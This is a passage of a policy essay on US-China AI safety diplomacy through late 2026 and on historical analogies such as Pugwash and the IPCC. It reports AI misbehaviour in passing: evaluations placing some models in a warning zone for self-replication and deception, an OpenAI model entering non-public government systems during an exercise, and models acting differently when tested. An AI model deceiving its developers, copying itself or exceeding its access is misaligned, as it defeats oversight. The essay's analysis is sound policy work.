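The scientists who sign joint statements address most of their demands to governments, and the organisers also hope that the talks build trust between China and the West. Governments that trust each other to some degree tend to keep talking when relations are bad, tell each other about their own accidents, and sometimes accept a disadvantage because they expect the other government to do the same. By the end of 2026, the American and Chinese governments were in contact about AI again and had promised to share some information, but neither had accepted a significant disadvantage.

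### Geneva and the two years after it

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks in November 2023, about two weeks after the Oxford statement came out. The statement probably had little influence on that agreement, because diplomats prepare summits months ahead. The United States sent technical experts to Geneva, while China sent diplomats. A diplomat without technical training can add little to a discussion of how to test a model for hacking skills. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), a Carnegie commentary, counts the earlier official dialogues as failures.

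In November 2024 the Chinese and US presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, credits the Geneva talks with this. But the agreement didn't change US policy, which had required human control since at least 2022, and no government would publicly endorse the opposite position. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants the two countries to add detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risk. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, which leaves open how much of the warning and analysis AI may do.

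None of the three IDAIS statements published by then had made human control of nuclear weapons a main demand, so the long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua is a more likely influence. Existing American policy probably mattered more than either the statements or the dialogue.

The governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026. In the meantime, scientists kept publishing joint statements, and many of the 12 unofficial dialogues that Concordia AI counts between China and the West continued. Keeping experts in touch was an achievement, but two years of meetings and signatures were not enough to bring officials back to formal talks.

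China held its first official AI dialogue with the UK in 2025, according to AI Safety in China, so it wasn't refusing to talk to Western governments in general. The obstacle was more likely its relationship with Washington. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called the long silence remarkable given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents it was causing.

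### Why officials started talking again

When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. The Chinese announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. The Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, seemed to have something broader in mind when he urged both countries to "check brakes before setting off".

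In April the London signatories warned that small groups would soon gain state-level hacking abilities, and a month later Bessent expressed a similar worry about small groups with powerful models. Both were probably reacting to models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which that spring found security flaws experts had missed for decades. Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* also connects AI safety's return to the agenda with the shock of Mythos.

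The timing suggests that the new models were the main cause. Joint statements had been coming out since 2023, so they can't by themselves explain why the governments changed course in May 2026. The governments might have opened talks that month even if no scientist had signed anything.

The scientists may still have influenced what the officials discussed. Just before the summit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a respected foreign policy think tank in Beijing, published an essay on relations with the United States. According to AI Safety in China, the essay cited the International AI Safety Report to show that general-purpose AI was advancing quickly and that its risks had become a global problem. It gave Mythos as an example and warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. This is the clearest written evidence that the scientists'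 work entered the debate around the summit, and the essay drew on their survey of evidence rather than a statement of demands.

Unofficial dialogue may also have influenced official talks through the people involved. In the same week Xiao, whose centre at Tsinghua runs the dialogue with Brookings, proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, talks on terminology, and a way to communicate about AI incidents. By November the governments had agreed to set up a channel for incidents, and Bessent expected to exchange testing practices. Both resemble Xiao's proposals, but other scholars, including Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, had similar ideas, and the Americans proposed the channel. The most likely explanation is that officials wanted to talk because of the new models, and that years of unofficial dialogue had given them tested suggestions to discuss.

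### The Washington and Shenzhen summits

Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026. They discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Americans proposed the alert system there and that chip export controls were not discussed. Leaving out chips was sensible, since they could easily have dominated the talks, as they have in several unofficial ones.

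Xi then came to Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and the incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of the announcement, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The Chinese text has an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents", while the White House text has a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents", because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new name, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used the old one. The presidents had agreed to discuss AI, although a reader who takes "super intelligence" in the scientists' sense, as AI that outperforms all humans, could conclude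 that they had agreed to discuss the dangers of such AI.

The channel does badly on the five-part test. It has an actor (each government) and an action (notifying the other). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that there is no public information on which incidents count, how soon a government must report one, who answers, or what happens afterwards. For example, in June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise. The public record doesn't show whether Washington would have to report such an incident to Beijing.

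A well-designed channel is still useless if nobody answers. Kimmel recalls that when a Chinese balloon flew over the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a line built for such crises, and the Chinese military didn't connect the call. An alert about AI would be even more awkward, because the government sending it would be admitting that one of its own companies had lost control of something. Such an alert from either government would be better evidence of trust than any of the joint statements.

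The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed on military AI, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. He first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that picks its own target would violate the first version but quite possibly not the second. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but the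 phrase means little without a list of them.

On the same day, Trump said at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead.

| Step | Result | Cost accepted | Likeliest main cause | Scientists' plausible part |
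|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | One meeting | None | Summit diplomacy | Very small |
| Nuclear understanding, Nov 2024 | Humans control nuclear decisions | None for the United States | Existing American policy | Small, through unofficial talks |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | Promise of a dialogue | None | New hacking capabilities | Some, on the agenda |
| Washington summit, Sept 2026 | Incident channel, on paper | None until somebody uses it | AI incidents and fear of more | Some, since scholars had proposed one |
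| Shenzhen summit, Nov 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | None known | Summit diplomacy | Small |

The most encouraging sign is that the US and China kept talking despite a dispute over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, but the presidents still met. By contrast, China suspended military and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. However, Trump and Xi also had tariffs and farm exports to discuss, so the meeting might have happened even without AI on the agenda. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who expect the chip rules to strain relations further.

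The governments had promised to hold the next round of the AI dialogue by the end of November. On 24 November, a Caixin article still described it as scheduled. Neither government appears to have announced that it took place, unless they count the Shenzhen summit itself. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Which tests bind developers

Gilad Abiri's article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next"), argues that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and that the natural next subject is what developers must do before they release a powerful system. In *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report on a speech he gave before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent expects the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. That exchange would be valuable, but it would not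 oblige anyone to test their models. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) also notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down.

If the two governments wanted to agree on binding tests, they would start from very different laws. China's are closest in form to a binding evaluation, since developers must register and test their models before offering them to the public. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) calls this system flexible and constantly evolving. But regulators designed it to control what AI writes and spreads online. They have since added rules on labelling AI content and on companion chatbots, and are beginning to cover agents. China's first national standards on AI security, issued in 2025, dealt with current harms rather than the dangers of more advanced systems, as AI Safety in China notes. A company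 that trains a model and uses it only internally doesn't need to pass the public-release tests.

In the United States, no federal law requires developers to test frontier models before release. An executive order of June 2026 started a classified process for evaluating the models' hacking abilities, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes it as "voluntary, contested, and incomplete". Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to pass any tests. About nine American agencies have some claim to the subject, and none is clearly in charge of evaluating models or deciding on their release. Responsibility is similarly unclear within the Chinese government. This could repeat the mismatch in Geneva, because an official invited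 to exchange testing methods may come from an agency that doesn't do the testing.

The European Union's AI Act is the closest in subject to what the scientists asked for. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, chiefly those trained with more than 10^25 operations, to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce this with fines since August 2026, and can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn. The code of practice that spells out these duties lists four dangers developers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. But developers still choose how much risk to accept, and must justify their choice.

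| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for illegal or politically sensitive content before public release | Required, with a pass mark | Absent | No general requirement |
| Test for help with weapons or hacking | Voluntary | Voluntary at federal level | Required for the most powerful models |
| Test for loss of control | Voluntary | Voluntary at federal level | Required for the most powerful models |
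| Who sets the pass mark for these dangers | Nobody | The developer | The developer, subject to the regulator |
| Can the government stop a release? | Yes, for services to the public | No general power | It can restrict or withdraw a model |

Suppose a company builds a model that gives polite and lawful answers but can break into most banks. In China the model could pass the compulsory tests. In the United States the company could take the voluntary test, do badly and release the model anyway. In the EU the company would have to look for the danger and reduce it, and the regulator could step in if it didn't do enough. None of the three has the London compact's agreed thresholds, which automatically delay a release. Nobody has combined China's requirement that a model pass tests before release with the EU's testing for dangers like this one.

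The joint statements had little influence on the EU rules either. European legislators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, only weeks after the first statement. Bengio helped write the safety part of the code of practice, which shows that a prominent signatory can influence binding rules. But the Commission had appointed him as an expert and would probably have done so without the statements, and the EU didn't need Chinese agreement to make its rules.

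China may yet go further. According to AI Safety in China, a senior Chinese legal scholar has called for a comprehensive AI law that would let the central government pause the development or deployment of systems that pose existential risks. This proposal is more drastic than anything in the IDAIS statements about a national government's powers over AI as a whole, and it came from China, which outsiders often expect to veto such ideas. But it is one scholar's proposal, and the legislature has shown no hurry to pass an AI law.

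### Similar tests, no common rule

Researchers can adopt similar methods even when their governments' laws remain different. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which tested leading models for seven kinds of severe risk. It set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that no model should cross. A model in the green zone is fit for routine use. One in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and a red result means suspending development, deployment or both.

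No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the lower yellow line for hacking or for doing AI research without supervision. Some reasoning models reached the yellow zone for copying themselves or for deception, and most models reached it for their ability to change people's minds. The researchers couldn't rule out that most models also belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. The hacking result was out of date in less than a year, when Mythos appeared.

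The seven risks look familiar beside the red lines that the IDAIS group had drawn in Beijing sixteen months earlier.

| Beijing red line, March 2024 | Closest Shanghai test, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Copying or improving itself | Self-replication; uncontrolled AI research |
| Seeking power | None directly |
| Helping to make weapons of mass destruction | Biological and chemical risks |
| Carrying out cyberattacks | Cyber offence |
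| Misleading its makers | Strategic deception and scheming |
| Not covered | Persuasion; collusion between AI systems |

The Shanghai researchers evidently drew on more than IDAIS. Their yellow lines are very close to the early-warning thresholds proposed in Venice, but American companies had been publishing safety policies with thresholds of this kind since 2023. The researchers also included persuasion, which OpenAI's policy listed as a risk to track but the Beijing red lines don't mention. Siddiqui and colleagues had found little about persuasion in earlier Chinese documents, so its inclusion is a sign of real change.

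Other Chinese work supports this. Chinese researchers have published papers on deceptive models and on more realistic tests of hacking ability. Concordia AI runs a platform that tests frontier models independently. Its report for early 2026, as summarized in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. American evaluators would mean the same things by these terms.

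If researchers in both countries would have arrived at similar tests without any joint statement, the statements are a poor measure of how much they agree. Evaluation reports from China and the United States have a lot in common, even though the two countries share almost no treaty commitments on frontier AI. It's hard to tell whether shared reading or joint meetings made the tests similar, because the same small circle of people reads the same papers, attends the same meetings and designs the tests. For example, Concordia AI, whose chief executive is an IDAIS signatory, helped write the framework behind the Shanghai tests.

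The consequences of similar tests may also still differ. The laboratory can call for suspending a model in the red zone, but it can't make Alibaba or DeepSeek suspend one. Zhipu AI, whose chief executive signed the Beijing red lines, promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish a safety framework with thresholds by the Paris summit in February 2025. It missed the deadline, as did some of the Western companies that had made the same promise.

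### Whether to talk, sign or get on with it

Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the search for common commitments is largely irrelevant. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons, whatever the other does. He argues that even the best scientists don't yet know how to keep more powerful AI safe, so for now it matters much more that both countries get better at it than that they make the same promises.

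Sheehan still thinks American and Chinese officials should talk. They could share general approaches to testing and warnings about new threats. Some of this would help a rival build better AI, but he thinks Americans should want even their adversaries to use a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Talks would also show each side how well the other understands the problem. If a Chinese official says his government takes a risk very seriously, the Americans needn't believe him, but an hour of technical questions will usually reveal whether anyone has thought about it. Sheehan calls this confidence in the other side's understanding, as opposed to trust in its intentions. He would turn China down if it offered safety measures in return for chips, because a country that adopts such measures only as a concession will carry them out badly.

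This is a good description of what the scientists' meetings are useful for, and it makes their vague wording much less important. But it relies on each country wanting to do enough by itself. Suppose a safety measure costs a country c, protects it from its own AI by an amount h, and would protect it by a further s if the other country took the same measure. The country will act alone if

h > c

A binding agreement is worth having when the measure fails that condition but passes this one:

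h + s > c

If better hacking tests cost a country $1 billion and save it $5 billion in damage, both countries should run them, and a treaty would add nothing. Suppose instead that a three-month delay before releasing a dangerous model costs the country that delays $10 billion and saves each country $8 billion. Neither would delay alone, because it would lose $2 billion. If both delayed, each would gain $6 billion. But each could gain $2 billion more by breaking its word while the other kept it, so they would need a binding agreement and a way to check compliance.

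Sheehan's approach works for the first kind of measure but not for the delay. He could fairly answer that the numbers could change. If better tests convinced a government that a dangerous model threatened its own people with $12 billion in harm rather than $8 billion, it would delay the release without waiting for anyone else. He also accepts that working in parallel may not be enough, and says the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. This is the weak point in his approach, because they can't negotiate a treaty and learn to verify it in a few weeks.

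The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, also wants the governments to talk but not sign anything. There is a precedent for its caution. In 2015 China and the United States agreed not to steal trade secrets through hacking to help their own companies. According to Kimmel, the deal was short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge what a hacker had intended. A promise to keep AI under "human control" could fail in the same way. But a rule against signing anything would also exclude useful documents. The governments need a written procedure for who answers the incident line at any hour, for example, and neither would give anything away by agreeing to one.

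Kimmel himself favors talks. For an article in ChinaTalk, he polled seven former American officials who had dealt with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in unofficial dialogues. They rated how valuable and how feasible official talks would be on twelve topics. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The people from the unofficial dialogues were more hopeful about almost every topic.

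A sample of thirteen people whom Kimmel found through his own contacts is weak evidence, but the difference between the two groups makes sense. The former officials had spent their careers dealing with the Chinese government, while the others had mostly talked to Chinese scientists and scholars. Each group may be right about the people it knows. If so, friendly meetings between scientists are a poor predictor of what their governments will sign. Not all former officials are pessimistic, however. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, several argue that talks would give Washington a valuable view of China's advances and weaknesses. That reason for talking doesn't depend on trust, though Chinese officials may also realize how much Washington could learn.

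The topics that ranked highest overall in Kimmel's poll were AI's role in making weapons, biosecurity controls, non-state actors and nuclear risk. All of them concern people misusing AI or governments misjudging each other. Loss of control isn't among them, which fits how the IDAIS statements narrowed between Shanghai and London.

People who want binding terms now can reply that low expectations are self-fulfilling, and that companies won't wait while diplomats build confidence. The London signatories asked for a legal compact for this reason. But Cai Cuihong has warned that China won't accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States defines alone, and Trump doesn't want any global rules. The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, they will almost certainly miss that deadline, and because the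 call named a date, the failure will be clear.

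## Earlier cases: nuclear arms, diplomacy, climate and medicine

The Global Call for AI Red Lines gave governments about fifteen months to act. Scientists who wanted limits on nuclear weapons waited much longer. The best-known unofficial talks of the Cold War began in 1957, and one of the main treaties linked to them came fifteen years later. Older cases can also show long-term effects that we can't yet see in the AI texts, such as what happens to a deliberately ambiguous sentence after fifty years.

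### Pugwash and the missile treaty

In 1955 Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell published a manifesto about the danger of nuclear war. Two years later about thirty scientists from East and West met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, for the first of the Pugwash Conferences, which have continued since. Supporters of IDAIS compare it to Pugwash. Noema credits Pugwash with influence on the partial test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, quote a 1972 Soviet memo with a similar list. The memo is from the papers of Mikhail Millionshchikov, a leading Soviet participant in Pugwash, who had an obvious motive to overstate its influence.

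Historians have looked closely at the ABM Treaty, which limited anti-ballistic missiles, the weapons that shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. American scientists came to see these defences as dangerous because a country that faced them would build more warheads to overwhelm them. In a crisis, they would also favour whichever side struck first, because its own defences would then have to stop only a weakened counterattack. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to defend no more than two sites each, and two years later they reduced this to one. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

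The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, drew on Russian archives and interviews to argue that foreign scientists and activists sometimes crucially influenced Soviet policy. In the case of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, he thinks American scientists convinced Soviet ones, who then convinced their leaders. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, a report on the Effective Altruism Forum, checks each step of his argument. The evidence is strongest for the first step. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after several informal meetings with Americans. There is little direct evidence of what Soviet scientists then told their leaders. But at a 1967 conference a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits and a Soviet military official argued against them, and the leadership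 noticed. The leaders would have learned less if the delegation had signed a bland joint statement instead.

The rival explanation is that Soviet leaders acted for their own reasons. They wanted an arms agreement with Washington, and if they had already decided that missile defence didn't work, they lost almost nothing by giving it up. They could also have heard the American argument from American officials. The report's author gives roughly even odds to this explanation and to Evangelista's, so calling the treaty a "big win" for unofficial diplomacy seems a bit generous.

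The two explanations may overlap. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* describes a letter in which Soviet scientists recalled that American physicists had persuaded senior Soviet physicists that missile defence was futile and counterproductive. If Soviet advisers got some of their pessimism about missile defence from Americans, the scientists may also have caused the leaders' doubts.

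In either case, a general declaration did not turn into a specific agreement by itself. The manifesto brought people together, but the Americans then spent years arguing for one specific idea to colleagues who disagreed. They had worked out that idea before the conferences.

IDAIS regulars can also keep arguing with each other, as Pugwash participants did, and some advise their governments. But they probably add less than Pugwash did. In 1957 Soviet and American scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear policy, whereas Chinese and American AI researchers read each other's papers all the time. The Soviet and American governments also controlled the missiles they negotiated over, while private companies build most frontier AI.

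### Seismometers before a test ban

By the 1980s the superpowers had banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. A technical dispute about cheating was one obstacle to a complete ban. American opponents of a ban claimed that the Soviets could muffle a blast by a factor of 300 by setting it off in a huge, deep cavern. The Soviets were suspicious of American demands for frequent inspections on their territory. According to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, a 1974 treaty that capped underground tests at 150 kilotons was not ratified until 1990, also because of disagreement about verification.

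Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, and Ronald Reagan declined to join him. Two months later the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov proposed a private laboratory to detect explosions, saying "We do not need anyone's permission to make it." But in May 1986, when Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, suggested joint monitoring stations, Velikhov spent a weekend getting government approval before he signed. This account comes from von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (2026). All three took part in these exchanges.

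The agreement provided for three stations around the main test site in each country. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) describes the purpose as showing that verification "is not an obstacle" to a moratorium or ban. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July, six weeks after the signing. They brought instruments that could record higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally use, because explosions are easier to tell from earthquakes at those frequencies. A Norwegian station had already detected a half-kiloton Soviet test this way in 1979. The teams later set off chemical explosions near the test sites to measure how well the local rock carried the signal.

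In August 1986 the US House of Representatives voted to stop nuclear tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviets did the same. Christopher Paine, who helped design the measure as a congressional staffer, recalls in *Christopher Paine Oral History* that the vote was "a complete surprise", even to campaigners for a ban. Von Hippel and colleagues say the Soviet display of openness had a dramatic effect on the House. But it took six more years to win over the Senate, and President George H. W. Bush signed a moratorium into law only in October 1992.

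Governments finished negotiating a comprehensive test ban in 1996, but it still isn't in force because nine of the countries that must ratify it, including the United States, have not. Even so, von Hippel and his co-authors believe that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has kept to it since 1998, though both Trump administrations have accused Russia and China of small tests.

Here too, the governments had their own reasons. Gorbachev had stopped testing before the Americans arrived, and they could not have set up their instruments without his approval. By the time the United States stopped testing, the Soviet Union no longer existed. According to the publisher's description of Evangelista's book, many observers think the peace movements had a negligible influence and that the Reagan administration alone deserves credit for ending the Cold War. But in a Russian history of the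 seismic project, Amramina and Pilipenko argue that the project got stalled official talks moving. The six-year delay before the United States stopped testing suggests that the project weakened an excuse for continuing, but could not make the American government want to stop.

Other joint work had mixed results. In 1989 a Soviet helicopter detected neutrons from the warheads on a Soviet cruiser 70 metres away, although American negotiators had insisted that only intrusive inspections could distinguish nuclear from conventional cruise missiles. Researchers also found a way to estimate a reactor's past plutonium production from its graphite. It was accurate in tests, but no arms control agreement has used it.

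The most direct success began at a workshop in 1991, when Thomas Neff, an MIT physicist, suggested to a Soviet deputy minister that the Soviet Union dilute uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. The eventual deal used up 500 tons of uranium from about 20,000 warheads and supplied about half the fuel for American nuclear power plants over two decades. The Russians badly needed the money, which must have helped the deal go through.

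The seismic project is a good example for the Singapore agendas to follow, because researchers can work on a disputed technical question before their governments agree on a policy. For AI, they might jointly test whether chips can be used to verify how much computing power a training run used. A joint test for deceptive models would be harder than seismic monitoring, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A thorough evaluation of a model could also expose a company's secrets, whereas seismometers reveal little except explosions and earthquakes. Velikhov's weekend is also relevant, because scientists could do this work on AI only if both governments let them.

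### The Shanghai Communiqué

Diplomats can also deal with disagreement by writing it down. In February 1972 Richard Nixon became the first American president to visit the People's Republic of China, after more than twenty years of hostility. According to the Nixon Foundation's *Creating the Shanghai Communiqué* (2013), the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, had rejected an earlier draft of the joint communiqué that smoothed over the two countries' differences, because he thought it was the sort of banal text that the Soviets would sign without meaning it. Sceptics make essentially the same complaint about the AI statements.

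In the *Shanghai Communiqué of 28 February 1972*, the U.S. and Chinese governments stated many of their positions in separate paragraphs.

| Subject | The American side | The Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | A negotiated settlement, based on a proposal by the United States and South Vietnam | "Firm support" for the communist side's proposal |
| Korea | Close ties with South Korea | Unification on the terms that North Korea proposed |
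| Japan | "The highest value" on friendly relations | Opposition to the revival of Japanese militarism |
| Kashmir | A ceasefire and withdrawal of forces | The same, but also support for Pakistan and for Kashmiri self-determination |

They then listed what they agreed on. Both wanted to normalise relations, reduce the danger of war, expand trade and stay in contact. Both opposed any country's "hegemony" in the Asia-Pacific region, by which they chiefly meant the Soviet Union's. These points were more believable because they followed two long lists of disagreements, without which they could have sounded like platitudes.

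Taiwan was the hardest subject. The Chinese side declared that Taiwan was a province of China and that all American forces must leave. The American side said it "acknowledges" that all Chinese on either side of the strait maintain there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it, and that it "does not challenge that position". A reader can take this to mean that the United States accepted the claim, or only that it recognized that others made it. The Americans also called the withdrawal of their forces an "ultimate objective" but set no date.

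The wording misleads even sympathetic readers. The Nixon Foundation writes that the text "recognized Chinese sovereignty", which is close to the Chinese interpretation and goes further than US policy.

The ambiguity let the two governments cooperate without settling who was right. A description quoted by the Nixon Foundation says the communiqué's basic theme was "to put off the issue of Taiwan for the future". The promise to reduce American forces as regional tension eased also gave China a reason to want the Vietnam War to wind down. But progress was slow. Historians at the U.S. Department of State note that the United States still had formal relations with Taiwan when Gerald Ford left office in 1977, and it recognised the People's Republic only in 1979.

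In the English text of the 1979 communiqué, the United States again "acknowledged" the Chinese position, but the Chinese text used *chengren* (承认), the usual word for diplomatic recognition. The postponed dispute has since resurfaced in quarrels between the two governments over American arms sales to Taiwan and official visits. The ambiguity probably made half a century of trade and diplomacy easier, but it did not bring the two countries closer to agreement about Taiwan.

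Scientists writing a joint statement on AI could easily copy the use of separate paragraphs, with one by signatories who think loss of control is likely and another by those who think it is a remote possibility worth preparing for. The two groups needn't be divided by country, since the disagreement probably isn't. The International AI Safety Report already describes such disputes, but without naming who holds each view.

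Deliberate ambiguity is much less suitable for AI. Both governments could leave Taiwan's status unsettled for decades, but a red line with two meanings would fail as soon as a company approached it. Nixon and Zhou also knew what they were leaving open, whereas scientists who use a word like *anquan* may not realise that they disagree.

### The sea-level range of 2007

By contrast, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published a figure that looked precise because scientists had left something out. Its 2007 summary for policymakers projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range covered the expansion of warmer water, melting glaciers outside the polar regions, and the slow response of the ice sheets. It excluded rapid changes in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because scientists had no agreed way to estimate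 them.

This was a large omission. An Antarctic ice shelf had broken apart in 2002, and the glaciers behind it had sped up in a way the models didn't capture. The West Antarctic ice sheet contains enough ice to raise sea level by about five metres.

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that governments now needed a full account of the uncertainty more than they needed consensus. Michael Oppenheimer had been a lead author of several IPCC reports, so this was criticism from inside. In extracts in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, they point out that the top of the IPCC's range for sea-level rise was lower than the 88 centimetres in its previous report. Readers could easily have concluded that the worst case had improved, but the scientists had left out the part they understood least. Oppenheimer and his colleagues also warned that policymakers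 become anchored to the numbers in a summary, while the caveats are "often cryptic or lost entirely". They compared this to early assessments of the ozone layer, which had played down the reactions that turned out to cause the ozone hole.

James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, criticized excessive caution among scientists, writing that "we may rue reticence, if it serves to lock in future disasters" (Hansen, 2007).

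The criticism wasn't entirely fair. *A closer look at the IPCC report*, a 2008 reply in Science, accused Oppenheimer and his co-authors of making misleading statements of their own. The IPCC had stated that the range excluded rapid changes in ice flow. It had also warned that the top of the range could be 10 to 20 centimetres higher if ice flow increased in step with warming, and that still larger values were possible. These caveats gave a careful reader enough information to avoid the mistake, but they didn't help a minister who remembered only "59 centimetres".

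The omitted part can matter a lot even if it is unlikely. Suppose a city builds a sea wall for a rise of 59 centimetres. If there is a 5% chance that the sea will rise by more than a metre and cause $40 billion of damage, it is worth paying up to $2 billion for a wall high enough to prevent that. An official who thinks 59 centimetres is the maximum would see no reason to pay for the higher wall.

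Later IPCC reports handled the problem better. In 2013 the panel included rapid ice flow in its projections, and the top of its range for high emissions rose to 98 centimetres by 2100. Abraham (2013), in *Experts say the IPCC underestimated future sea level rise*, took the update and a new study as signs that the earlier projections had been too low. In 2021 the panel gave a likely range of up to about a metre for very high emissions, and added separately, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres. Hulme, in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, reports that the panel asked its writers to seek the "full range of views" for the 2021 report but did not explain how.

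AI scientists could use the 2021 format almost unchanged, stating what nearly all of them expect and then describing the worst outcome some of them can't rule out, with a note on how confident they are. People who doubt the worst case could still sign, because they would only be agreeing that others take it seriously for stated reasons. Hulme notes that the IPCC's rules also permit formal minority reports, but its members seldom use them. Minority reports would be even easier to add to a two-page statement.

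The joint AI statements give no estimate of the danger of losing control, so they can't anchor readers to a low one. They can still mislead through emphasis. The London statement mentions loss of control so briefly that a reader could wrongly conclude the signatories had stopped worrying about it.

Climate scientists also had an important advantage, because they could observe ice sheets and study earlier warm periods, whereas nobody has observed a loss of control on the scale that worries the signatories. Hulme thinks that even the IPCC has trouble meeting Miller's conditions for treating a consensus as evidence of knowledge, so the AI scientists should expect more trouble.

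### How often doctors follow vague advice

Medicine, unlike the cases above, provides a measurement of the harm done by vague wording, because doctors' organisations publish a lot of written advice and researchers can count how often doctors follow it. Grol, Dalhuijsen and colleagues (1998), in *Attributes of clinical guidelines that influence use of guidelines in general practice*, took 47 recommendations from ten Dutch guidelines on conditions such as sore throats, sprained ankles and high blood pressure. Four assessors judged whether each recommendation was vague or controversial, among other attributes. Then 61 general practitioners recorded what they did over three months, which gave 12,880 decisions to compare with the recommendations.

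The doctors followed the advice in 61% of the decisions overall, but the rate varied a great deal with the kind of advice.

| Description of the recommendation | Followed when it applied | Followed when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Vague and non-specific | 36% | 67% |
| Controversial | 35% | 68% |
| Demands a change of routine | 44% | 67% |
| Based on research evidence | 71% | 57% |

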